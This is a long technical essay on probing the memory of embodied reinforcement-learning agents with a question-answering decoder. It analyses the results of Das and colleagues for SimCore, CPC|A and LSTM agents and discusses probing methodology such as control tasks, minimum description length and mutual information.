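Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th word, $E[w_i]$ its embedding, $r_i$ the hidden state after that word, and $c_q$ the resulting 64-number code for the whole question. The LSTM is useful because word order matters. "What is the color of the chair near the table?" and "What is the color of the table near the chair?" contain the same words, so adding up the embeddings would give the same code for both.

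A second LSTM combines this code with the agent's memory. It has two layers of 256 units, like the agent's core, so it can start from a copy of the agent's internal state $h_t$ instead of from zeros. It then runs for 12 steps and receives the same question code at each one:

$$d_0 = \mathrm{sg}[h_t], \qquad d_j = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\text{answer}}(d_{j-1},\, c_q), \quad j = 1, \ldots, 12$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The room is paused during these 12 steps, so no new camera frame arrives. The steps give the decoder more computation to pick out the information relevant to the question. In the example, it has to find whatever in $h_t$ encodes a green object and convert it into a form from which the next network can decode the word "bed". Das and colleagues chose 12 after trying other numbers of steps.

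The final state $d_{12}$ goes through a small feed-forward network that assigns a score to every word in a vocabulary of 1,000. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(\cdot \mid h_t, q) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(d_{12})\big), \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = -\log p(z \mid h_t, q)$$

Here $z$ is the true answer, "bed". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{answer}}$ updates the word embeddings, the decoder's two LSTMs and the scoring network. The appendix describes the scoring network as having two layers of 256 units in one place and 200 units in another, so anyone rebuilding the decoder has to choose its size.

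Only a small part of the vocabulary can be correct. The pair counts in the table imply 66 possible answers: 50 object names, 10 colours, four numbers, and "yes" and "no". A decoder that has learned only what kind of answer each template takes will be right about 2% of the time on shape questions and 10% on colour questions.

The decoder learns while the agent is still learning to explore, so it has to adapt if the contents of the agent's internal state change. Das and colleagues average their results over three training runs. They measure top-1 accuracy at the last step of each episode, which is the share of episodes in which the decoder gives the true answer the highest probability. The green bed may be out of view by then, so the measure tests whether the agent's state retains information after the image that supplied it is gone. It does not distinguish episodes in which the agent is looking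 at the bed from those in which it last saw the bed many seconds earlier.

The decoder can also run earlier in an episode. Slides by Das and colleagues track the probability of "grinder" over time as an agent explores a room with an aquamarine grinder, which shows when the information becomes available and whether it remains available.

### What each comparison agent controls for

Das and colleagues trained five agents because an accuracy score is hard to interpret by itself. With a score of 60%, for example, the decoder might have guessed well, or the questions might be so hard that 60% is close to the best possible result.

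The question-only agent receives images in which every pixel is zero, so its decoder can learn which answers are common but nothing about the particular room. This control was a response to problems in earlier work. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) describes a method that never looks at the house and gives the most frequent answer to the same question in the training data. It was right 48.45% of the time. The best published agent that explored the house was right 53.58% of the time when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.32% when it started 50 steps away.

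Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, found the same weakness by replacing one input at a time with zeros and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A model that received only the question answered 48.8% of the Embodied Question Answering questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for the full model and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. Half of the bathtubs asked about were grey, for example, so a model could get their colour right half the time without seeing them. On the *IQA* dataset of Gordon and colleagues, which has randomised scenes, the question-only model did no better than chance.

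The 2020 room is also random, so the answers to its colour questions should be hard to guess. For yes-or-no questions, one answer can still be more common than the other. In a room with few objects of any one type, most pairs of types have the same count because both counts are zero, unless the generator corrects for this. The question-only agent measures how much such regularities help on each template.

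The plain LSTM agent sees the room but learns only from the exploration reward, with no predictive loss. Its accuracy therefore shows how much information about objects an agent retains when trained on that reward alone.

The CPC|A agent adds a contrastive predictive loss to the same core, and the SimCore agent adds a generative one. Both are trained to predict, so a difference in their accuracy suggests that the kind of prediction matters. The contrastive loss depends on which false examples are used, so Das and colleagues tried several ways of sampling them and report the best results.

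The fifth agent, "No SG", has no stop-gradient, so the decoder's errors also train its LSTM and convolutional network. Das and colleagues call it an oracle and use it to estimate how hard the questions are in this room. Their slides compare it with the agents of Embodied Question Answering, which also learn from whether their answers are right. Unlike those agents, No SG receives the question only through its decoder, so it cannot go and look for the green object when the question is about it.

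No SG makes failures easier to interpret. If it answers a type of question well and the plain LSTM agent does not, the camera images contain enough information and a core of that size can hold it. The plain agent's failure must then come from what its training led it to store or how it stored it. If No SG also fails, the question may be too hard for this core and decoder. No SG is not a strict upper limit, because a single network must learn exploration and all the question types at once, and improving at one can make it worse at another.

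Das and colleagues built a second room in DeepMind Lab to check that the comparison did not depend on the first. It contained six different objects from a pool of 20. They used nine colours, asked only about colour, and changed no hyperparameters.

### What the question adds to a probe

Because the question specifies the property, the decoder can use one set of weights for all nine templates. It can also use what it learns about the word "blue" from counting questions to answer shape questions. Adding a property no longer requires designing a new output layer if the answer is a single word.

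The question also allows a test that separate probes could not offer. For the shape template, Das and colleagues split the combinations of colour and shape into a training set and a test set. The decoder might be trained on shape questions about a blue car and a green table, but never a blue table, and then be tested on "What shape is the blue object?" when the correct answer is "table".

The wording of that question and its answer both appear in training, but never together. A separate probe for the shape of the blue object would learn that "table" is never correct and would give it a probability near zero. A shared decoder might do the same if it had memorised a list of answers for each colour. To succeed, the decoder has to use the word "blue" to find an object in the agent's state and then name that object as it would one of any other colour. In the Embodied Question Answering data, by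 contrast, *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* found that only six of the 933 test questions did not also occur in training.

### How open-ended the questions are

The decoder that Das and colleagues trained can handle only a narrow range of questions, although they describe the space of questions as "essentially open-ended" and write that researchers can pose "arbitrarily complex questions" to an agent. Those descriptions are true of English, but the decoder's nine templates produce fewer than 6,000 different questions, even with every combination of words filled in. The decoder had no pretraining on text, so it learned only the words and sentence patterns in its training data. It would fail on "Is the chair behind the bed?" even if the agent's state held a perfect map, because no template contains "behind".

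Adding a template requires a program that can compute the correct answer in the simulator, and then more training. This takes less work than building a separate probe, but the researcher still has to decide in advance what to look for. None of the nine templates covers the agent's position or direction, or the layout of the walls, all of which the earlier probes measured.

The decoder is also limited to one-word answers, so it can name the object near the bed but cannot describe the route to it. The programs behind *Embodied Question Answering* can report that a question is ambiguous or does not apply, but Das and colleagues trained their decoder only on questions that had a correct answer, so it has no learned way to reject a question. If asked about a green object in a room without one, it would still return the most likely word in its vocabulary.

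## What the 2020 agents could and could not answer

Das and colleagues could decode most answers about colours and shapes from the internal state of the SimCore agent, but almost none from the plain LSTM agent or the CPC|A agent. On questions such as "What shape is the green object?", the decoder was right 72% of the time with SimCore's state and 6% with CPC|A's. The agents' rewards on the exploration task did not reflect this difference, since every agent that could see earned a high reward, and the two with predictive losses, SimCore and CPC|A, earned the most.

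### Accuracy by question type

The table lists the percentage of questions the decoder answered correctly at the end of an episode. The numbers in parentheses are gains, in percentage points, over the question-only agent, whose decoder can only guess. The "Contrastive" column gives the results for the CPC|A agent.

| Question type | Question-only | LSTM | Contrastive | SimCore | No SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
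| Attribute: shape | 4 | 4 (0) | 6 (+2) | 72 (+68) | 96 (+92) |
| Attribute: colour | 10 | 10 (0) | 8 (−2) | 81 (+71) | 81 (+71) |
| Existence | 63 | 54 (−9) | 64 (+1) | 72 (+9) | 60 (−3) |
| Count by shape | 24 | 34 (+10) | 39 (+15) | 39 (+15) | 45 (+21) |
| Count by colour | 24 | 38 (+14) | 39 (+15) | 57 (+33) | 57 (+33) |
| Comparison by colour | 49 | 53 (+4) | 50 (+1) | 56 (+7) | 51 (+2) |
| Comparison by shape | 70 | 70 (0) | 70 (0) | 73 (+3) | 76 (+6) |
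| Nearness: shape | 4 | 4 (0) | 6 (+2) | 30 (+26) | 41 (+37) |
| Nearness: colour | 9 | 9 (0) | 10 (+1) | 59 (+50) | 72 (+63) |
| Overall | 29 | 31 (+2) | 32 (+3) | 60 (+31) | 63 (+34) |

Das and colleagues give a margin for each score, presumably the standard deviation over the three training runs. The margin is 3 points in most cells and at most 4 in the rest, except for the LSTM agent on existence questions, where it is 6. Differences of 2 or 3 points between agents could therefore be noise. The overall score is within a point of the plain average of the nine rows above it.

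Guessing works much better on some question types than on others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare across rows. It helps to ask how much of the possible improvement over guessing an agent achieved. If $a$ is the agent's accuracy and $b$ is the question-only accuracy, both in percent, that share is

$$\frac{a - b}{100 - b}$$

For SimCore, the share is 79% on colour and 71% on shape. It is 55% on nearness questions about colour, 43% on counting by colour, 27% on nearness questions about shape, 24% on existence and 20% on counting by shape. It is lowest on the comparison questions, at 14% for colours and 10% for shapes.

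Das and colleagues rank attribute questions as the easiest, followed by nearness questions and then counting questions. They do not rank comparison questions. SimCore's 73% on comparing numbers of shapes is one of its highest scores, but a decoder without any visual information gets 70%. An agent that counts badly would be expected to do poorly on comparisons, since each comparison depends on two counts.

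### Small gains and scores below guessing

According to Das and colleagues, all the agents perform better than the question-only baseline, which is true of the overall scores but not of every question type. The LSTM agent was 9 points below the baseline on existence and only equalled it on five other types. CPC|A was slightly below it on colour, and even No SG was 3 points below it on existence.

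On existence questions, a decoder that ignored the agent's state and always gave the more common answer would be right about 63% of the time. The LSTM agent scored 54%, below the baseline. Its state can't hold less information than no state at all, so the shortfall must come from the decoder's training or from variation between runs. For example, the decoder may have learned to rely on features of the state unrelated to the answer. If such effects can lower a score by 9 points, SimCore's 9-point gain on existence questions should be treated with some caution, and its 3-point gain on comparing shapes shows very little.

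SimCore also did better than No SG on existence (72% against 60%) and on comparing colours (56% against 51%), and equalled it on colour and on counting by colour. No SG's performance is therefore not an upper bound, although Das and colleagues call it one. SimCore was 24 points behind on shape, but its lead on existence made up for part of that and helped keep its overall score close to that of No SG, which was trained to answer (60% against 63%).

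The agents whose states seemed to contain nothing about colour or shape made sizeable gains only on counting questions. The correct count is always from one to four, and the question-only agent scored 24%, about what random guessing would give. The LSTM agent scored 34% and 38% on the two types of counting question, and CPC|A scored 39% on both. CPC|A and SimCore scored the same on counting by shape, although SimCore was far better at naming shapes.

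Oddly, a decoder had some success at predicting the number of blue objects even though it could not predict the colour of the chair. Possibly the states encoded roughly how many objects were in the room, though Das and colleagues did not test this. Rooms with four chairs probably contain more objects on average than rooms with one, so the total would help a decoder guess the number of chairs. The agents could have picked up the total from their rewards, which are among the inputs to their core. If this is right, SimCore's 39% on counting by shape may not depend on recognising shapes. SimCore scored 57% on counting by colour, 18 points above CPC|A, which suggests that it used some information about colours.

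The counting results show that a decoder could extract some information about quantity from the LSTM and CPC|A agents, even though both lacked decodable knowledge of which object had which colour or shape. Das and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude on their slides that SimCore captures decodable knowledge about the environment while CPC|A and the non-predictive agents do not.

### Nearness questions without distances

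SimCore scored 59% and 30% on the nearness questions, well above the 9% and 4% for guessing. Das and colleagues count these scores as evidence that the agent encodes and retains spatial relations, but a decoder may have been able to reach them without information about which objects were close together.

With 50 equally likely object types, most rooms that contain a cushion contain only one. A decoder could therefore answer "What is the color of the cushion near the bed?" by ignoring "near the bed" and giving the colour of any cushion in the room. Ignoring "near the bed" works less well for "What is the red object near the bed?", because there are only ten colours and a room often contains several red objects.

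A rough calculation shows how accurate the shortcut could be. Suppose a room has 20 objects, the maximum, with types and colours drawn independently. A decoder that had the type and colour of every object but no information about their positions could pick a matching object at random. It would be right about 85% of the time on colour questions and 47% on shape questions. SimCore's information about types and colours was imperfect, so we can multiply these figures by its accuracy on the simple attribute questions (81% for colour and 72% for shape). This gives about 69% and 34%, slightly more than it scored. The shortcut would be more accurate with fewer objects in the room.

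The shortcut would also explain why SimCore did about twice as well on nearness questions about colour as on those about shape. The calculation does not prove that SimCore's state lacked spatial relations, and it would not apply if Das and colleagues deliberately added a second cushion elsewhere in the room, which they do not mention doing. A proper test would use only rooms with a second cushion of a different colour far from the bed. Without that test, the nearness scores are further evidence that the state encodes which colour each object has, but little evidence about whether it encodes where the objects are relative to each other.

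### Why the contrastive agent failed on shapes

CPC|A learned to predict the future and explored at least as well as the plain LSTM agent, but the decoder's answers about shapes and colours were still no better than guesses. CPC|A's state did, however, contain more information about the room than the LSTM agent's. Das and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a top-down view of the room, as Gregor and colleagues had done for their random cities, and the error was lower for CPC|A.

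They also varied the contrastive loss by changing the number of prediction steps, the number of false examples, and whether the false examples came from the same trajectory as the true frame. They reported that none of these changes raised question-answering accuracy above chance. This evidently refers to shape questions, since CPC|A scored 39% on counting, well above the 24% for guessing.

CPC|A's high reward shows that it visited the objects, so a failure to visit them cannot explain the difference between the two agents. A smaller memory or shorter prediction range cannot explain it either, because CPC|A had the same core architecture and prediction range as SimCore.

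The explanation that best fits earlier evidence is that the contrastive loss did not require information about object identity. Gregor and colleagues had explained their contrastive model's poor maps similarly. The 2020 room has the same L shape in every episode, so a randomly chosen false frame will usually differ from the true one in the agent's position and direction, which are enough to reject most false frames. Taking false frames from the same trajectory makes object identity even less useful, because all those frames show the same set of objects. Guo and colleagues' teleport experiment also fits this account, since their contrastive agent kept track of objects much better when touching them changed what it would see next.

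This account could also explain the better maps. A state that encoded where objects stood, but not what they were, would help reconstruct the room from above and might help with counting, but it would not help the decoder choose between "bed" and "car". All of this is conjecture, because Das and colleagues did not measure what kind of information improved the maps.

A related possibility, also conjectural, is that CPC|A's image encoder discards object types before they reach the memory. SimCore has to predict the pixels of a future frame, which training cannot change, whereas CPC|A has to recognise an embedding of the frame produced by its own encoder. If that encoder stopped distinguishing beds from cars, the true embedding could still be easy to recognise from the position it implies, so the loss need not rise.

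CPC|A's state may have contained the shapes in a form that the decoder could not read. Das and colleagues tested decoders of different depths on SimCore and the LSTM agent, but not on CPC|A. Their implementation of the contrastive loss may also have been suboptimal. The paper gives the size of the classifier that tells true frames from false ones as 512 units in one place and 64 in another, so it is unclear how powerful the classifier was.

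One could test the first explanation by taking the false frames from the same position and viewing angle in a differently furnished room. Only the objects would then distinguish them from the true frame, so a contrastive loss would have to rely on what the objects look like. If shape accuracy rose, the problem would be the choice of false examples rather than contrastive prediction itself. The 2020 results show only that the versions Das and colleagues tried did not make shapes decodable, not that contrastive losses cannot do so.

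### New combinations of colour and shape

Das and colleagues also tested the decoder on combinations of colour and shape left out of its training questions, such as a green bed. They tested only SimCore, because the other agents had done too badly on the original questions. Accuracy on the new combinations was somewhat lower than on the training combinations, but well above chance and above all the baselines, so the decoder had not simply memorised answers for each colour.

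Das and colleagues withheld combinations from the decoder's questions and answers, not from the agent's surroundings. The agent could see green beds throughout its training, and its predictive loss penalised it for failing to predict their pixels. The test therefore does not show that the agent could represent a combination it had never encountered. Even the decoder may have received states from rooms containing a green bed while learning to answer questions about an object of another colour.

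The agent's states for beds of different colours must have something in common that the decoder could use. Otherwise, a decoder that had never learned the answer "bed" for the green object would have had no way to find it. The state might represent colour and shape separately. But the agent might also store something closer to an image of each object, in which beds of all colours look similar, and the decoder might separate shape from colour.

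For this reason, Das and colleagues are more confident about the decoder than about the agent. They conclude that the decoder extracts information in a comparatively compositional way, treating colour and shape as parts it can recombine. They regard the result as only circumstantial evidence that the agent's state is organised the same way. A stricter test would also remove green beds from the agent's training rooms, then put one in a test room and ask about it. The test also covered only one template, so it does not show whether the decoder could combine what it learned from different templates, for instance to count the blue objects near the bed.

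### The same ranking in a second room

The experiment in DeepMind Lab produced the same ranking. The decoder was most accurate with SimCore's state, and less accurate, by about the same amount, with the states of CPC|A and the LSTM agent.

Das and colleagues changed no hyperparameters for the second room, so tuning for that room cannot explain SimCore's advantage. The replication also makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on how Unity draws objects or on the L-shaped layout. But its questions covered only colour, the question type SimCore answered best in the first room, so it does not show whether the weaker results on counting, comparison and nearness would look the same elsewhere. It also does not show whether CPC|A would have done better with settings chosen for the new room.

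### When reward requires knowledge of the state

It makes sense that the LSTM agent earned high reward even though colours could not be decoded from it, since its reward did not depend on colour. Lambrechts and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on reward lose information about irrelevant variables as they train. They estimated mutual information, which in theory captures any kind of statistical dependence, so their evidence does not depend on decoding a particular answer. However, their estimate comes from a trained network and is a lower bound.

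A harder test is whether an agent can earn a high reward without representing the facts that the reward depends on. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward and state learning separately in tasks built around finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol determines which state it moves to. In the parity task, for example, the automaton's two states record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

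The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment chooses at random on the others. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. To do well, the agent has to keep track of the state and use the steps it controls to steer the automaton.

Because the rules of the automaton are known, it is possible to calculate the best achievable result. Let $V(q, r)$ be the probability of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left under perfect play, $c$ the probability that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q, a)$ the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. Then

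$$V(q, r) = c\, \max_a V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1) + (1-c)\, \mathbb{E}_a\, V(\delta(q,a),\, r-1)$$

with $V(q, 0)$ equal to 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. In the parity task, a perfect agent always succeeds if it controls the last step and succeeds half the time if it does not, so with $c = 0.5$ the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 67% of the best result. Allchin reports every agent's reward as a percentage of the best result in this way.

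Allchin then tests whether a linear probe can read the automaton's true state from the agent's network. The score is again the share of possible improvement over a baseline, which here is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. Separate networks of the same design learned to report the state almost perfectly when trained directly to do so, so the probe's failures on reward-trained agents are not due to the network being too small to keep track of the state.

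Agents trained with A2C, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, did no better than random play on the parity task, and the probe did no better than chance. Five times as much training did not help. On a task about divisibility by three, the same increase in training raised reward from 51% to 95% of the best result, and the probe's accuracy rose from 2 to 34 points above its baseline. PPO, a stronger algorithm, generally improved both measures without the extra training. In these tasks, agents that earned more reward often learned more about the state as well, and agents often failed at both together. Reward and knowledge of colour were not linked in this way in the 2020 room.

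The largest experiment used 153 new, randomly generated automata and agents trained with PPO. The probe failed on 106 of them, meaning it achieved less than half of the possible improvement. It failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, and on 20 of the 50 others. In a permutation automaton, the effects of earlier symbols are never erased, so the agent has to keep a running record of the whole sequence. More complex probes and different cut-offs for failure gave similar results.

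The probe failed on 106 automata, and the agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only 2 of them. The median was 48%. So when the reward depended on the state, agents rarely earned a high reward unless the probe could decode the state.

This limits how far the study supports the 2020 finding. Both show that a researcher cannot infer from an agent's score what its state contains. But the 2020 LSTM agent lacked facts that its task never required, and Allchin's results give little reason to think that successful agents commonly lack facts their tasks do require. The settings also differ greatly. Allchin's agents read symbols rather than camera images, an agent that remembers every symbol can determine the automaton's state exactly, and none of the synthetic tasks has more than 11 states.

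Allchin also found the opposite mismatch in a task where the sequence had to end in 1000. The probe was 62 points above its baseline, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. In a similar task, Allchin edited the agent's activations to change the decoded state and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. Across five training runs, the action changed accordingly in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Some of these agents apparently used the decoded information, while others used it little or not at all.

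In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, Allchin found no case of high reward without a decodable state. On the short tasks where the models could improve their reward, the probe could already decode part of the state before any reinforcement learning. A pretrained model therefore starts from a different point than the randomly initialised agents in the other experiments.

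The closest parallel to the comparison between SimCore and CPC|A is Allchin's experiment with a predictive loss. The automaton tracked the remainder of a binary number after division by five, and Allchin added a symbol to each observation. With some probability the symbol identified the automaton's current state, and otherwise it was noise. The agent learned to predict the symbol before seeing it. The probe was only 14 points above its baseline when the symbol was always noise, but 47 points above when the symbol identified the state 10% of the time. In the second case, reward reached 93% of the best result. Training the agent to predict the symbol therefore made the state easier to decode only when the symbol depended on the state. If CPC|A could recognise future frames by position alone, its failure on shapes has a similar cause.

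Allchin then removed the predictive loss but kept the informative symbols. The probe was still 38 points above its baseline, and reward was 90% of the best result, so most of the improvement came from the better observations. In the 2020 room, the LSTM agent, which also had no predictive loss, stayed at the guessing rate on colour questions. The difference is probably due to the rewards. Allchin's extra symbols helped the agent earn reward, so it could learn to use them from reward alone. Remembering colours in the 2020 room earned the agent no reward, so it had to be trained to store them through the predictive loss.

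## Whether a correct answer comes from the agent or from the decoder

When the decoder correctly named the green object from SimCore's state, it may have computed part of the answer itself, since a trained network can compute things that its input holds only in raw form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised the general objection that if a representation is a lossless encoding of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score could therefore mean that the representation has the structure in question, or only that the probe has learned the task.

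### What a decoder can contribute

If an agent's memory stored every camera frame, it would contain no separate record that the green object is a bed. A strong decoder could still learn to recognise beds in the stored frames and answer well, so the score would mostly measure how well the decoder recognises objects.

The 2020 agents could not have worked this way. An uncompressed frame of 96 by 72 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, takes 165,888 bits, and an episode has 900 frames. The agent's state is 1,024 numbers, which hold at most 32,768 bits at the usual 32-bit precision, so it cannot keep most of what the camera delivers. It could still hold a compressed impression of how each object looks, which is plausible for SimCore because its loss is computed on pixels.

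A decoder can also use regularities in the questions, and one pretrained on text would already have learned many more. These regularities help very little with the shape questions because the rooms are furnished at random. The decoder's weights do not depend on the room, so any information specific to the green object in a given room must come from the agent's state. SimCore's 72% is therefore good evidence that the state carries information about the object's shape. It does not show whether the state already separates beds from cars or whether the decoder has to derive that distinction from something closer to a picture.

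A weak decoder causes the opposite error, answering incorrectly even though the agent's internal state contains the information. This may have happened with Gregor and colleagues' slot memory.

### The 2020 depth test

Das and colleagues tested the decoder's effect by varying how many steps its answering LSTM runs. With SimCore's state, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell with more. With the plain LSTM agent's state, accuracy stayed at chance for every number of steps.

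This supports a comparison between the agents, because both decoders had the same design and received the same questions. A decoder that could produce the answers without using the agent's state should have succeeded with both agents. But the rise from 1 step to 12 means that the 72% depends on both SimCore's state and the particular decoder, and a decoder with fewer steps would have made the same agent appear to know less.

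The fall in accuracy after 12 steps must come from training, because running the decoder for longer removes nothing from the agent's state. Gradients may be harder to use over a longer chain of steps. If training can fail at 20 steps, it may also have failed to find the best possible decoder at 12.

Das and colleagues conclude that the LSTM agent is limited by a lack of useful representations in its state, not by the decoder's capacity. The evidence for this is narrow. An LSTM reuses the same weights at every step, so the longer decoders had more steps to compute but no more weights. The paper reports no decoders with wider layers or a different architecture, and every decoder had to learn from a state that was changing during training. The CPC|A results are also a reason for caution, since the agent's state improved the reconstruction of the room's layout while its answers about shapes stayed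 near chance.

The LSTM state may well lack information about colours and shapes, but the depth test shows only that one kind of decoder could not find it. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions in language models, describes a consensus on probing in general that a negative result is weak evidence that the information is absent.

A stronger probe can memorise its training data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 nonlinear probes of language models. Of the 591 that fitted their training data well, 426 failed almost completely on new data, which showed that they had only memorised. The paper acknowledges that a larger probe might find information where these found none. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, a nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra in the cases where a linear probe did badly.

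### Linear probes

The oldest remedy is to keep the probe so simple that it can do little work of its own. Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turn the sums into probabilities:

$$p(\cdot \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Such a probe succeeds only if the activations already encode the answers along fixed directions. Training it is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. A drop like the unexplained one after 12 steps would therefore not occur with this probe.

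Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe can do better on a later layer of a network even when that layer contains less information. No layer of an image-recognition network can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it. Yet in ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, because the network had been converting the information into a form that a linear classifier could read.

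A linear probe needs different weights on the state for different questions. If it added a weighted sum of the question code to a weighted sum of the state, the question would shift the scores by the same amount in every room. The state would then favour "bed" over "car" equally strongly whether the question was about the green object or the red one. The shape template would need ten linear probes, one for each colour, each with 50 outputs.

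Das and colleagues did not try linear probes, and even their one-step decoder is nonlinear. If ten linear probes reached accuracies close to 72%, that would show that SimCore had already sorted objects by shape. Accuracies near 2% would show only that the information is not in linear form, since the full decoder can extract it.

### Random labels as a control

Restricting a probe to linear functions does not stop it from memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second task with meaningless labels, which they called a control task. The real task was to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a pretrained language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity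 as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score by memorising words. Selectivity also changes how ELMo's layers compare. With a linear probe, the first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorised words.

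In the 2020 room, a combination of colour and shape would correspond to a word. A researcher could give each of the 500 combinations a random name, so that the correct answer for a green bed is always "soap" and for a red bed always "plane". If the decoder learned these names as easily as the real ones, its 72% would not show that the state represents beds of different colours in a similar way. The test on withheld combinations partly serves the same purpose, because a decoder that had memorised each combination separately would fail on new ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that a control task for counting letters in words is unnecessary if the test words never occur in training, because memorising cannot help.

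*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns random labels by giving each question about a set of images a random answer. This method would be useless for the shape template, which has only ten different questions, because the decoder could learn ten arbitrary answers without using the agent's state.

Shuffling real answers is another option, and would help explain the puzzling counting results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's states at successive positions in its reasoning. Position alone partly predicts the label, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. For the 2020 agents, one could shuffle the answers to "How many chairs are there?" among rooms with the same total number of objects. If the LSTM agent's 34% came only from a rough estimate of that total, a decoder trained on the shuffled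 answers would do just as well.

Such correlates are a common problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that wrongly triggered probes for visual concepts, and found that the building probe seemed to rely on sky and the car probe on roads. Random furnishing removes most such correlates from the colour and shape questions, but not from the counting questions.

Selectivity has weaknesses as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least prone to learning tasks on its own. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. If a word can be recovered from the activations, so can any fixed tag attached to it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*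 (2026), selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties, and for some others it exceeded the real probe's score.

### Measuring the effort of decoding

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine two people who both have the list of states. Only the first has the answers, and she must send them to the second in as few bits as possible. Any regularity that links states to answers makes the message shorter.

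In their online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ answers without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible answers. Both people then train identical probes on those answers. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, where a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and both retrain on everything sent so far. With the questions added, the total length is

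$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_n \mid h_n, q_n)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after it has learned from the first $t_i$ answers, and $S$ is the number of blocks. The fewer examples a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, the shorter the code. A second version, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a simple rule adds less to the code's length than a complicated one.

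Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code for the random tags was far longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs on that layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by description length never did. The variational method also pruned unnecessary units, leaving 33 to 75 in each of the later layers of the probes for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones.

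To run this test on the agents from the 2020 study, a researcher would freeze each agent, record its states and the correct answers in many rooms, and train new decoders on increasingly large portions of this data. If SimCore's state already sorts objects by type, a decoder should need few rooms to learn the 50 names. If the state holds blurred pictures, the decoder would first have to learn what 50 kinds of object look like, and the code would be longer even if the final accuracy were 72% in both cases. The published learning curves cannot show which is true, because the agent and the decoder were learning at the same time.

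A useful comparison would be to replay SimCore's frames and actions through an untrained core of the same design and probe that. Voita and Titov found that a probe could identify parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy from a version of ELMo with random upper layers, close to the 97.8% from the trained network, but with a code about 50% longer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and several other methods can produce plausible findings on randomly initialised networks, and calls for tests against explicit alternatives. The plain LSTM agent scored at chance, which suggests that an untrained core would also do poorly, though training on reward may have erased details that a random network would keep.

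### Usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restricting the probe. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(Z;h)$, the number of bits by which knowing the state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Z$. Any probe provides a lower bound:

$$I(Z; h) \ \geq\ H(Z) - H_g(Z \mid h)$$

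The difference $H(Z) - H_g(Z \mid h)$ is a lower bound on the information that the state $h$ carries about the answer $Z$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the answer without the state and $H_g(Z \mid h)$ is the average cross-entropy loss of probe $g$. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so one view is that researchers should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the distinction is valid in information theory too.

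Pimentel and colleagues also point out that, under their definition, a language network's activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the input sentence, and they contain exactly as much if every sentence produces different activations. Mutual information then cannot show what the network has achieved. The problem is milder for an embodied agent, which has to compress hundreds of frames into a small state, because mutual information can measure how much survives that compression.

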